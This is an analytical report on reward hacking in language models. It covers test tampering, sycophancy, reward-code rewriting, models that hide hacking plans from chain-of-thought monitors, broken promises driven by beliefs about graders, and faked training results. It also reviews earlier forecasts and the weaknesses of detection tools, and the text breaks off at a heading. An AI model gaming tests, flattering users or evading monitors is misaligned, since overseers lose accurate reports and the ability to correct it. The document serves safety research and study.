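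In causal Goodhart, optimising the proxy bypasses whatever made it correlate with the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, someone or something tries to game the proxy. Gao and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as a model actively manipulating the proxy. They thought their own models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

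The cases in this report can be sorted this way, but only roughly. The boat race looks extremal, because a boat that follows the course earns points as it makes progress, but a boat in the lagoon can earn them without making progress. Sycophancy looks largely causal, because answers that agree with a well-informed user are often good, but adding agreement to a bad answer does not improve it. Test tampering is adversarial even on the narrow description, because the agent changes the measure. On this comparison, test tampering has a different mechanism from sycophancy and counts as new.

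Special-casing complicates this result. Correct code normally causes the tests to pass. Storing the expected answers makes the tests pass without correct code or any change to the tests, so this too is causal Goodhart. The distinction is then between two tricks that the same coding agent might use, rather than between chat models and reasoning models. One could avoid this by counting every deliberate attempt to game the tests as adversarial, as the broader definition allows, but then the classification depends on what the model was trying to do, which can't be determined from the four variants.

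The distinctions do matter for repairs. Gao and colleagues calculate that when developers collect fresh human feedback and retrain the reward model k times along the way, the true reward rises by b × d × log k, using the constants for reinforcement learning. The calculation assumes that these constants stay the same from round to round. Retraining reduces the damage that Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart, but it does not reduce the regressional part.

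### What reasoning training adds

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) used four pairs of models to make the before-and-after comparison that Nishimura-Gasparian proposed in 2025. They wrote eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user would not want. For example, a customer-service bot could share its rating link more readily with friendly customers than with angry ones, a data-entry agent could invent a summary of an article whose file was empty, and a coding agent could make its code pass an incorrect test.

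In all four pairs, the model exploited the settings 32 to 170 percent more often after reasoning training. The OLMo pair had the smallest rise, 32 percent, and its "before" model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two reasoning models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had the next smallest, 56 percent. Averaged over the models, the exploit rate rose by 43 percent in the non-coding settings and by 301 percent in the coding settings.

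This is the clearest evidence so far that reasoning training contributes to the failure, since the two models in each pair share most of their history, but it does not show how. The models may have learned particular exploits during training, much of which consists of coding tasks, and carried them over to similar tasks. Alternatively, learning to reason at length may encourage exploits even when training never rewarded one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations because they could not see the training tasks or what the models did in them. The large rise in coding fits the first explanation, but there was also a smaller rise elsewhere, so the second remains possible.

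Greater skill also explains part of the rise, since the models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry before reasoning training. After it, they more often wrote down facts that would help them cheat, for example that an invented summary would still earn points. The earlier models might have noticed the same facts without mentioning them.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. More reasoning should make exploits more common if they result from deliberate reasoning, but if they result from habit, it might give the model a chance to decide against them. All six models tested at both low and high effort exploited tasks more at high effort, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Yet the two Claude models exploited tasks most often, or tied for most often, with no reasoning,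 and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploits. Both habit and deliberate reasoning seem to contribute, in proportions that vary with the model and the task.

### A habit or a picture of the grader

The finest of the three levels separates these two processes. One model might habitually add a marker that skips a difficult test, only because training reinforced doing so. Another might represent the grader, meaning the program or model that scores its work, and look for whatever will score well. Both can produce the same file, but if the grader's criteria change, only the second model changes its behaviour.

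Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a test on this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's grader favours one behaviour while, for example, OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. No document showed a model acting on them. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed in the direction of what each copy's documents said the grader favours.

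This design addresses two problems. If a prompt stated the grader's preference, a capable model might recognise a test and behave accordingly. If a model learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it might conclude that users like it too, and following the grader would then look the same as serving the user. Setting the grader against a rival removes that ambiguity.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The first tests used harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots favoured the grader more as training went on. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so later snapshots had not simply become better at absorbing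 the documents.

In a second test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. When the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task, the late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time, close to its rate before it had seen any documents. When they stated that the grader rewards honesty, the rate fell to 9 percent. For an early snapshot the rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points in the early snapshot to 78 in the late one.

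Even at the finest level, where the case for a new mechanism is strongest, the evidence is of an existing tendency growing stronger. The late snapshot was clearly not acting from habit alone, since that would leave the gap near zero. But the early snapshot already had a gap, and in the style tests the lean towards the grader trended upwards across the run. The same training process produced both the weak version and the strong one. This resembles the bridges, where a minor factor became dominant without any change in the physics.

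A further experiment suggests that the two processes are hard to keep apart. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, had trained two models to pass coding tasks in a way that led them to edit the test files. That is a specific trick, and it could have remained a habit. Højmark and colleagues found instead that the models had become more sensitive to the grader's supposed tastes in general. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for a version of Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the trick. Teaching a model one hack apparently also taught it, to very different degrees, to care what the grader wants. (Other experiments have found that such training can spread to misbehaviour that has nothing to do with tests.)

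The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run of one family of models and short programming tasks. On two of the four evaluations that the researchers examined most closely, the rise was smaller and less certain. They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It reliably identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but on three of four evaluations it scored the user-pleasing model as leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this result to how they trained that model.

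There is independent evidence that a model's representation of its grader affects its behavior. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 distinguishes internally between tasks that are easier and harder to hack, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

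### A rule based on interventions

One can change something and watch which failures change with it, instead of choosing a level of description in advance. Two failures would then share a mechanism to the extent that the same change alters both. This rule makes sharing a matter of degree, and it bears on whether a repair for one problem will help with another, which developers already care about.

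Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) comes close to directly testing the rule for sycophancy and tampering. Models were trained on a series of tasks that began with agreeing with a user's political views and moved on to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. After this training, models rewrote their own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14 percent, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward code in 100,000 trials, though about 137 cases would be expected at the same rate.

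The researchers then trained the sycophancy out of the model. Tampering fell substantially but remained more common than in the model that had never gone through the series. General training in harmless behaviour made no significant difference. Under the rule, sycophancy and tampering shared part of a mechanism in this model, but some of the tampering had a cause that remained after the sycophancy was gone.

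But the researchers may have created the link between sycophancy and tampering themselves. They rewarded sycophancy and then checklist fraud, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a private place to plan. The experiment shows that training which rewards sycophancy can contribute to tampering, but not that models which learned to tamper through ordinary reasoning training did so for the same reason.

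Another experiment from 2024 started with less serious hacks, which spread more widely. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo four sets of multiple-choice tasks that rewarded exploits, including telling people what they already believed. The model wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest reward. They repeated this for 15 rounds. On four sets of tasks that the model had not trained on, its rate of reward hacking rose 2.6 times on average.

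The increases ranged from one percentage point, in a task about hiding an incriminating email, to 19 points, in a task about choosing code. In the code task, the model chose between a sound solution that failed a faulty test and one that just listed the expected answers. Rewarding exploits in one group of tasks made the model more willing to choose special-cased code in another. In its private reasoning, the model also wrote more often about how someone would evaluate its answer. These changes suggest a shared process at the finest level, although picking an option from a list takes much less skill than tampering with a real test suite.

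Researchers can also find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, then steer the model by strengthening or weakening the activity along that direction. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes one way to find such directions for concepts related to reward hacking, including deception and awareness of being evaluated. The method compares the model's activity on pairs of sentences that are as alike as possible except for the concept. The sentences are unrelated to coding, so that the direction reflects the concept and not programming vocabulary. Researchers could steer a chat model and a coding agent along the same direction to see whether the chat model's flattery and the agent's tampering both change.

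Anthropic's work on emotion-like patterns in Claude comes close to doing this, and the result complicates the rule. The Decoder reports that strengthening a pattern associated with desperation made Claude hack rewards more often, while strengthening "calm" reduced the hacking. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions*, activating patterns associated with "happy", "loving" and "calm" led to sycophancy. If "calm" alone has this effect, strengthening it makes reward hacking rarer and sycophancy more common.

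Under a literal reading of the rule, tampering and flattery share a mechanism because one change alters both. But a developer who used that change to stop tampering might make the model more flattering. The rule should therefore account for the direction of each effect. If a change increases or decreases both failures together, they share a cause that a single repair could address, but if it reduces one and increases the other, they share only a component and need different repairs.

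The rule also needs to be limited to changes specific enough to leave the model's ordinary abilities roughly intact. Making a model much weaker would reduce almost every failure that requires skill, but that wouldn't show that flattery and tampering share a mechanism. Reasoning training isn't specific enough either, because it makes a model better at many things at once. The increase in exploits it caused in both coding and non-coding tasks is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it first appears.

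Applied strictly, the rule can also split up the failures being compared. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreeing with a user who is wrong and praising a user insincerely are functionally independent inside language models, and that both are independent of genuine agreement. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) hypothesizes that sycophancy can come from warmth, from seeking approval or from avoiding conflict. Of these, seeking approval is most like working out what a grader will accept. Some kinds of sycophancy may therefore share a mechanism with test tampering while others do not.

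*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) builds one steering direction from cases in which models give way on facts and another from cases in which they give way on opinions, then uses each direction on the other kind of case. Researchers could examine the question of mechanism more closely by applying this design to flattery and test tampering, preferably in a pair of models from before and after reasoning training. If steering against flattery reduced tampering by a similar share in both models, reasoning training would probably have strengthened an existing process. If it reduced tampering only in the earlier model, tampering in the later model would have a separate cause.

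## Whether earlier theory predicted it

Under the prediction criterion, test tampering is new only if no earlier theory predicted it. We check this by reading what people wrote beforehand, whereas a steering experiment like that one would compare the causes of two failures after both had happened. Researchers have written about gamed rewards for at least ten years, so it may seem obvious that someone predicted test tampering.

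But much of that writing is too loose to count as prediction. A prediction has to come before the event, and it has to be possible to prove it wrong. It should also specify the conditions under which the failure will appear, roughly when it will appear, or how to distinguish it from other failures. "AI systems will sometimes do things their designers did not want" is not a prediction in this sense, because no realistic result could contradict it.

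### Predicting a fact and fitting a theory to it

Philosophers of science distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating it, which means fitting a theory to something already known. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure in 1915. Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that a known fact like this can still support a theory, provided the theorist did not use it to build the theory.

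John Worrall developed this into a rule about how scientists use facts. If they adjust a theory until it yields a fact, they can use the fact to choose between versions of the theory, but it doesn't support the general idea behind all the versions. One of his examples is Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that God had created the rocks with the fossils already inside them, a view that would have fitted any fossils.

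Most people who wrote about reward hacking before 2025 already had examples of it, so those examples can't count as successful predictions of their theories. If someone now adjusts an old theory to fit what reasoning models did, that behavior can't count as a successful prediction either.

### Gamed rewards and blocked exploits

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that reward hacking was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". They compared it to software bugs, since a longer program is more likely to contain a bug and an agent with more strategies is more likely to have one that exploits the reward. They expected the problem to get worse when agents act over longer periods.

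"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) pointed out that physical hardware, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward. An agent with enough freedom of action could therefore tamper with that hardware, as a board-game player might tamper with the sensor that counts its score. OpenAI's o3 did something close to this nine years later when it changed the time measurements that decided its score.

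"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) already cited agents that won video games through glitches, and an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio picking up signals from a nearby PC. The boat race, which Amodei helped describe later that year, was similar enough to these cases that it adds little support for the paper's predictions. Tampering by coding agents adds more, since nobody in 2016 had an agent that could edit a repository.

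Amodei and colleagues also warned that hacks often go undetected inside a larger system. Nishimura-Gasparian describes a case from Sakana AI, a company that built an agent to speed up code for graphics chips. Sakana's evaluation first ran a reference program, which left its answer in memory. The agent's program reused that memory instead of calculating the answer. Sakana missed this, and independent researchers found it after the company released the agent.

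A second early theory concerns what happens after a fix. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry from the mid-2010s, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an AI whose best option is one that people dislike, so its programmers add a penalty for it. He argues that "the next-best thing to do may be a very similar thing" that just escapes the penalty. In his main example, programmers forbid an AI that maximises happiness from giving people heroin, so it turns to cocaine. After further bans, it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and later to advertise it.

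The argument has three stated preconditions. The AI must be searching for whatever meets some standard, so that blocking one solution leaves the standard in place. The domain must have too many possibilities for anyone to list all the neighbouring solutions, as in chemistry but not noughts and crosses. And the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Coding tasks with imperfect tests meet all three conditions if the model is searching for ways to pass. The closest match so far is an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for planning hacks in its chain of thought mostly stopped mentioning them but kept hacking.

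Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, replied beneath the entry that he largely agreed but doubted that anyone would build such a system. He thought reasonable people would see that it was hopeless to maximise something while ruling out bad solutions one at a time. In 2025, Nishimura-Gasparian was less confident of this and expected that the remedy developers would most likely try was training against obvious hacks.

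### Models that understand their training

By 2022 theorists could be more specific because they had large language models to think about. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagined a company that trains one powerful model, Alex, on many kinds of task, using human feedback and other measures of performance. She expected Alex to "play the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible to the company's researchers while "intentionally and knowingly disregarding their intent whenever that conflicts with maximizing reward".

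Cotra's conditions are that Alex can plan creatively, that acting against the researchers' intent is sometimes rewarded during training, and that Alex understands what it is and how people train it, which she calls situational awareness. She thought GPT-3 had little of this awareness. A dog that steals food when nobody is looking has more, and Alex would resemble a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking.

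Cotra also wrote that if the company hires more thoughtful evaluators, Alex's incentives shift towards manipulating those evaluators instead. A distinguishing sign of a model playing the training game should therefore be that its behaviour follows whatever it believes its evaluator rewards. Højmark and colleagues tested almost exactly this in 2026 and found that a late snapshot of o3 kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed about its grader. Cotra made her forecast before that result existed, and the result could easily have come out the other way. It comes from only one training run, but no other forecast discussed here has passed such a specific test.

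Her larger forecast is much harder to test. In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra says she expects an AI takeover eventually if developers keep scaling up this kind of training, even if they look for unintended behaviour and train it away. If the world avoids a takeover, she thinks it will be because people became worried enough to change strategy. No single year without a takeover counts against the forecast. She also described the Alex story as a simplification, not the course of events she thought most likely.

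Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann took up the idea of situational awareness in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They predicted models that "behave as intended most of the time" and exploit the reward only where they expect supervisors not to notice. They called this deceptive reward hacking in 2022 and later renamed it situationally aware reward hacking. The precursor they gave was a 2001 experiment in which digital organisms evolved to recognise an evaluation, stop the unwanted behaviour during it, and resume afterwards.

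"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" gives the hypothetical example of a model that fakes experimental data because its training rewards new findings. Something similar happened when METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model. After failing a few times, o1-preview made the script copy the reference model and add random noise to its weights to simulate training. But the same passage in the paper also suggests that a model might manipulate the stock market or design addictive apps, and when many papers list many possible failures, some will come true by chance.

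Ngo, Chan and Mindermann added a caution that may be right but makes their theory harder to refute. They wrote that early hacks might be crude and easy to detect, but that once developers had penalised those, supervisors would struggle to tell better behaviour from more careful hacking. Because the theory fits both visible hacks and their disappearance, Claude Opus 4.5's clean record on Thaman's standard tasks is little evidence for or against it unless someone has an independent way to find hidden hacks.

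### Sudden change and the cost of getting caught

Jacob Steinhardt, who had also worked on *Concrete Problems*, was more concerned with how abruptly behaviour can change. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he warned that machine-learning systems can quickly come to look different. In a 2022 series of posts, summarised in *More Is Different for AI*, he wrote that "we should expect ML to exhibit more qualitative changes as it scales up". He supported this with cases from other fields, such as uranium, which does nothing special in small amounts but starts a nuclear reaction when enough of it is packed densely together. None of these claims specifies a particular failure, so almost any surprise would confirm them.

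His 2023 essay, *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, makes riskier predictions. Steinhardt put the chance above 50 percent that two emerging abilities, deceiving supervisors and planning over long horizons, would both lead to reward hacking in future models. That is the only probability any of these authors gave for reward hacking, although he gave no date. He also described researchers who had trained a model on its own chains of reasoning, keeping only those that reached the right answer, and suggested that this could teach a model to plan. Reasoning training also rewards models for reaching the right answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after such training, and all four hacked more often afterwards.

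The part on deception includes a small calculation. Suppose people rate answers from 1 to 7. An honest good answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that nobody catches gets 6.5, and one that somebody catches gets 1. If a deception succeeds with probability p, it pays when

6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6

which means that p must exceed 5/5.5, or about 91 percent. Steinhardt concluded that open deception might not appear until models had become skilled enough to get away with it almost every time. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time would never try, and one that succeeds 92 percent of the time would always try. He expected the real change to be smoother, since some questions are easier to lie about than others.

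Reasoning models began hacking before they were good at hiding it. In one of its attempts to copy the scorer's answer, o3 left a comment in its code calling the method a "cheating route". Steinhardt's calculation can account for this with different numbers. A program that checks code gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, with no extra penalty for a failed hack. If a hack passes with probability p and an honest attempt passes with probability q, hacking has the higher expected reward whenever p > q. Even a clumsy hack that works one time in four is enough when honest work succeeds one time in five. This also fits Nishimura-Gasparian's observation that many hacks come after a model has tried and failed to do the task normally.

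By Worrall's rule, though, the clumsy hacks of 2025 do not support the repaired theory, because they prompted the repair. Steinhardt had limited the original argument to rewards from a human supervisor, so the coding cases do not strictly refute it. A fair test would penalize failed hacks in one training run but not in another, and check whether the penalized model stops trying to hack until it gets better at it.

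### The case against reward-seeking

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. He saw no reason in this to expect the trained network to pursue reward, though he thought many people assumed it would. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses "reward but no task completion" over "task completion but no reward", whether or not it represents reward internally. He did not expect training to produce such agents.

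If he is right, hacks should mostly be habits that a particular training run happened to reinforce. They should differ between models with different training, and an agent that never came across a hack in training should have no habit of using it. The boat's circling fits this prediction well.

The late o3 snapshot fits Turner's argument badly, because its honesty depended on what it had read about its grader. The snapshots also increasingly sided with the grader when the documents put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership or the users. That is close to the choice in Turner's definition, but he required a reliable preference, and theirs was far from total. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which pushes a network directly towards actions that scored well. DeepSeek trained R1 with a method of this type, so the limit doesn't exclude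 reasoning models as a group. OpenAI has not published how it trained o3.

### How the predictions fared

| Source | Predicted behaviour | Stated conditions | Observed in 2025 and 2026 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | More reward hacking, including tampering with the score | More complex agents and environments, longer tasks | Coding agents altered tests and timers; all 13 of Thaman's models hacked more on harder tasks | Capable chat models that rarely hacked |
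| Arbital, mid-2010s | A blocked exploit gives way to a close neighbour | A search for solutions, a rich domain, no exact definition of the goal | A penalised model hid its plans and kept hacking | Newer Claude models with almost no hacks on Thaman's tasks |
| Cotra, 2022 | Models knowingly break intent when it pays | Planning, situational awareness, training that sometimes rewards violations | o3 admitted that its hacks went against the user's intention; a late snapshot followed its supposed grader | Models that stated their hacks openly; misbehaviour that basic fixes left in place |
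| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022 | Models hack only where supervisors will not notice | Situational awareness | Faked training and invented results | Blatant hacks (though the authors allowed for crude early cases) |
| Steinhardt, 2022 and 2023 | Sudden qualitative changes; hacking through deception and planning | Larger scale, longer horizons, more freedom of action | More hacking after reasoning training | Overt hacks by models that could not hide them |
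| Turner, 2022 | Trained agents do not reliably choose reward over the task | Model-free policy-gradient training (added in 2023) | Hacking varied widely with training and task | A snapshot whose behaviour depended on beliefs about its grader |

The six forecasters in these rows were not all independent. Steinhardt helped write the 2016 paper, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann took one of their central conditions from Cotra. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

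Nobody in the table predicted that models would hack so openly. Cotra expected Alex, her hypothetical model, to appear safe and aligned at all times, but OpenAI's models wrote down their plans to cheat, and o3 told METR that its hack was not what the user wanted. Amodei and colleagues made roughly the opposite mistake when they wrote that an exploit is not a bug from the agent's point of view, only part of how the environment works. That describes the boat-racing agent, but o3 could evidently tell a hack from a solution.

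It is also hard to explain why reports of test tampering were rare from late 2022 to 2024, when companies released chat models far more capable than any game-playing agent. GPT-4o rarely hacked in Thaman's tests even though it had files and a command line, so capability and opportunity were evidently not enough. The rarity therefore can't be fully explained by a lack of files to tamper with, which would have fit the 2016 paper's condition about complex environments. The theorists did better on the milder failure of these years, telling humans what they want to hear, which Cotra listed among the ways to earn reward.

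Differences between developers are the third gap. On Thaman's standard tasks, OpenAI's o3 hacked regularly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 never did, although both companies train their models with reinforcement learning. The more capable Opus 4.5 also hacked less than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the opposite of the predicted trend. In 2025 Nishimura-Gasparian had seen fewer hacks from Google's models than from OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but could not tell whether Google's models hacked less or had been tested less. Kouremetis and colleagues later found that Gemini 3 Flash cheated about as often as the average model in their study when nothing forbade cheating, so less testing is plausibly part of the explanation. Such differences fit Turner's view better than the others, because in that view the details of each training run determine how a model behaves.

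Cotra may also have been wrong to expect that simple measures, such as better feedback and training against observed misbehaviour, would remove most everyday problems. One of her examples was a model that erratically deletes an entire codebase. In 2025 many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, regularly hacked its tasks. Her claim could still come true, because it concerned a model able to automate scientific research, which the models of 2025 were not, but companies sold those models without having fixed their everyday misbehaviour.

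### What a correct prediction leaves open

If a theory is broad enough to cover every gap between a proxy and a goal, no case of reward hacking can be new under it. Each correct prediction also adds little support for such a theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broad theory gives a 95 percent chance that some model will game some test, and a sceptic gives 90 percent. When it happens, the odds in favour of the theory rise by a factor of 95/90, or about 1.06. If a narrower theory gives an 80 percent chance that a model will change its behaviour when only its beliefs about the grader change, and the sceptic gives 10 percent, then observing that change raises the odds in favour of the narrower theory by a factor of eight.

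The prediction criterion therefore depends on how one words the prediction, just as the behaviour criterion depends on how one describes the act. Test tampering counts as old if the prediction is "Models will exploit their rewards", but as new if it is "Models will admit to cheating and cheat anyway, at rates that differ widely between developers", because none of these authors wrote anything like the second.

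A general prediction can also be correct without specifying which model will fail, when, or what to do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reviews ten years of research on reward hacking, concludes that the field lacks "a theory of when and why this happens", and turns to criminology for hypotheses. That conclusion is a little too strong, since Cotra and Steinhardt both gave reasons and conditions, but nobody in the table predicted when reward hacking would begin or in which kind of model.

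Defenders of general theory can reply that it at least helps developers know where to look, and good evidence supports this. Amodei and colleagues suggested isolating the agent from its reward signal. Doing so would have kept o3 from finding the right answer in METR's scoring software, and Sakana's agent from reusing the reference program's memory. The advice was nine years old by then, but it was one of ten unranked suggestions in the paper, which ranged from capping rewards to setting trip wires, weaknesses that developers plant and watch.

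A prediction gives developers reason to treat a mild failure as one of a series. A developer with no theory who finds 19 dummy files in a repository may repair only that task, while one who accepts the 2016 argument will check every other task in which the agent can reach the code that scores it. Arbital's argument gives developers reason to look for close variants after each repair, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's gives them reason to distrust a drop in reported hacks that follows a penalty.

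These inferences hold only while the theory's conditions are met, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems will still apply to systems that could take over. The theories also don't help much with timing. The 2016 forecast gave no indication of when test tampering would appear, and a developer who checked it each year against the latest chat model would have found little tampering until reasoning training began.

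## Whether earlier tools could detect it

A developer who looked for test tampering every year would also have needed a tool that could find it. Under the detection criterion, a later failure is new in kind if the tools available when researchers studied an earlier one could not have detected it.

Developers of language models have mainly used six kinds of tool, listed here in roughly the order in which they appeared.

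| Tool | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | The answer that the rater sees | Flattery, or a robot hand that only looks as if it is grasping |
| Offline test sets | Answers to questions fixed in advance | Failures for which nobody wrote a question |
| Classifiers on outputs | The finished answer or code | Invented results that look plausible |
| Monitors on actions | Commands and edited files | Harmful steps that resemble ordinary work |
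| Monitors on the chain of thought | The model's written reasoning | Hacks that the model does not write about |
| Internal probes | Activity inside the network | Hacks unlike the probe's training examples |

The OpenAI model's dummy files passed the original tests, and they would also have fooled someone who rated only its final message. But tests the model had never seen would probably have exposed them, and so would any programmer who opened the files. Both checks are older than language models. The hack therefore counts as new if the earlier tool is a rating of the final message, but not if it is code review.

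The result also depends on which earlier failure the new one is compared with. In 2016 researchers could watch the boat but had no written reasoning to read. By 2024, Denison and colleagues could read the private reasoning of models that rewrote their own reward code. A hack that shows up only in the chain of thought is therefore new compared with the boat race, but not with the 2024 experiment.

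### An old failure that passed its tests

The criterion depends on tools catching the failures of their own time, which they sometimes don't. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

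OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. Offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how small groups of users react to different versions, people seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions.

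None of the pre-release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in both training and the test. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

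Sycophancy was a known failure by April 2025, and the company could have tested for it, since Denison and colleagues had measured it the year before. The detection criterion gives a sensible answer here only if "could detect" means that a suitable tool existed somewhere. If it means that the company's own checks would have caught the failure, an old failure counts as new whenever a company doesn't test for it.

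### From finished code to written reasoning

Evaluators can check more in code than in a conversation. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, used three methods to detect it. It hid 30 percent of each task's tests, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. It also checked whether the agent had edited the test files, and it asked a language model to judge the finished solution.

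The researchers found the judge much more effective than the hidden tests. Hidden tests can catch special-casing, because a program that only lists the answers to known questions has no answers for new ones. But code written without cheating can also fail a hidden test, and the program o3 wrote to take the answer from METR's scoring software would presumably have passed any hidden test scored the same way.

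Language-model judges also make mistakes. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports a manual review of 34 randomly chosen cases for each model used as a detector. When the detectors caught a hack, they usually pointed to specific pieces of code. They tended to miss hacks when the user in the transcript seemed happy with the work, or when the agent was open about a flaw such as inefficient code. A satisfied user could mislead a detector much as flattery misleads a human rater.

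Monitors that read a model's actions cover more than the finished code, but it is hard to know what they miss. METR's monitor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short prompt, found four of the five known hacks by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the check for high scores found three. Two of the hacks were found by both methods, so if the methods miss hacks independently, there were about 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 in all, and both methods missed one. The true number may well be higher, because a subtle attempt that fails produces no high score and is also hard for a monitor to spot. METR could not use the high-score check on many HCAST tasks, because the only possible scores were pass and fail.

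A model's chain of thought can reveal the purpose of its actions. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a less capable model caught a reasoning model's misbehaviour more effectively when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. The same work included the experiment in which the penalised model hid its plans and kept hacking.

METR also ran a small trial with OpenAI, using 2,752 of its past queries to o3. A classifier scored each one for signs of reward hacking, and OpenAI shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and ten random others. METR found that the flagged chains of thought contained reasoning about hacks, often in terse, incomplete sentences. The trial could not show how many hacks the classifier had missed. Even if all ten random cases were clean, up to about a quarter of the rest could still have contained hacks, at 95 percent confidence.

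Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is often so revealing. The first is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, though different training could remove this tendency. The second is that they have to think out loud on hard tasks. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers as the model produces each piece of text. A later layer's results can reach an earlier one only through the text the model has written, so any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the chain of thought.

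This argument applies to sabotage that needs long planning. It applies less well to reward hacking, where the appeal of a shortcut is often that it takes less thought than the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets the answer from a problem's ID without mentioning it. The researchers look for such cases by cutting the chain of thought short at various points and making the model answer immediately. If the model scores well after only a small part of its reasoning, it has probably taken a shortcut. On their tasks, this method detected hacks better than reading the chain of thought did. It presumably works less well on easy problems, which a model could also solve early without a shortcut.

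Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, so they do not depend on what the model writes. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three small open models on ordinary instructions, on examples of reward hacking, and on mixtures of the two. They trained probes on the versions fine-tuned on only one kind of data, then tested them on the versions fine-tuned on mixtures. They scored the probes with F1, which combines recall (the share of hacks flagged) with precision (the share of flags that are right). Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers, the probes' F1 scores in these tests ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

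The experiment used GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth, so it cannot show that probes catch hacks that someone reading the answers would miss. Wilhelm and colleagues also deliberately taught their models to hack. A developer would need a probe that works on a model that learned to hack during ordinary training, perhaps in a form that the probe's examples did not include.

### How often a flag is right

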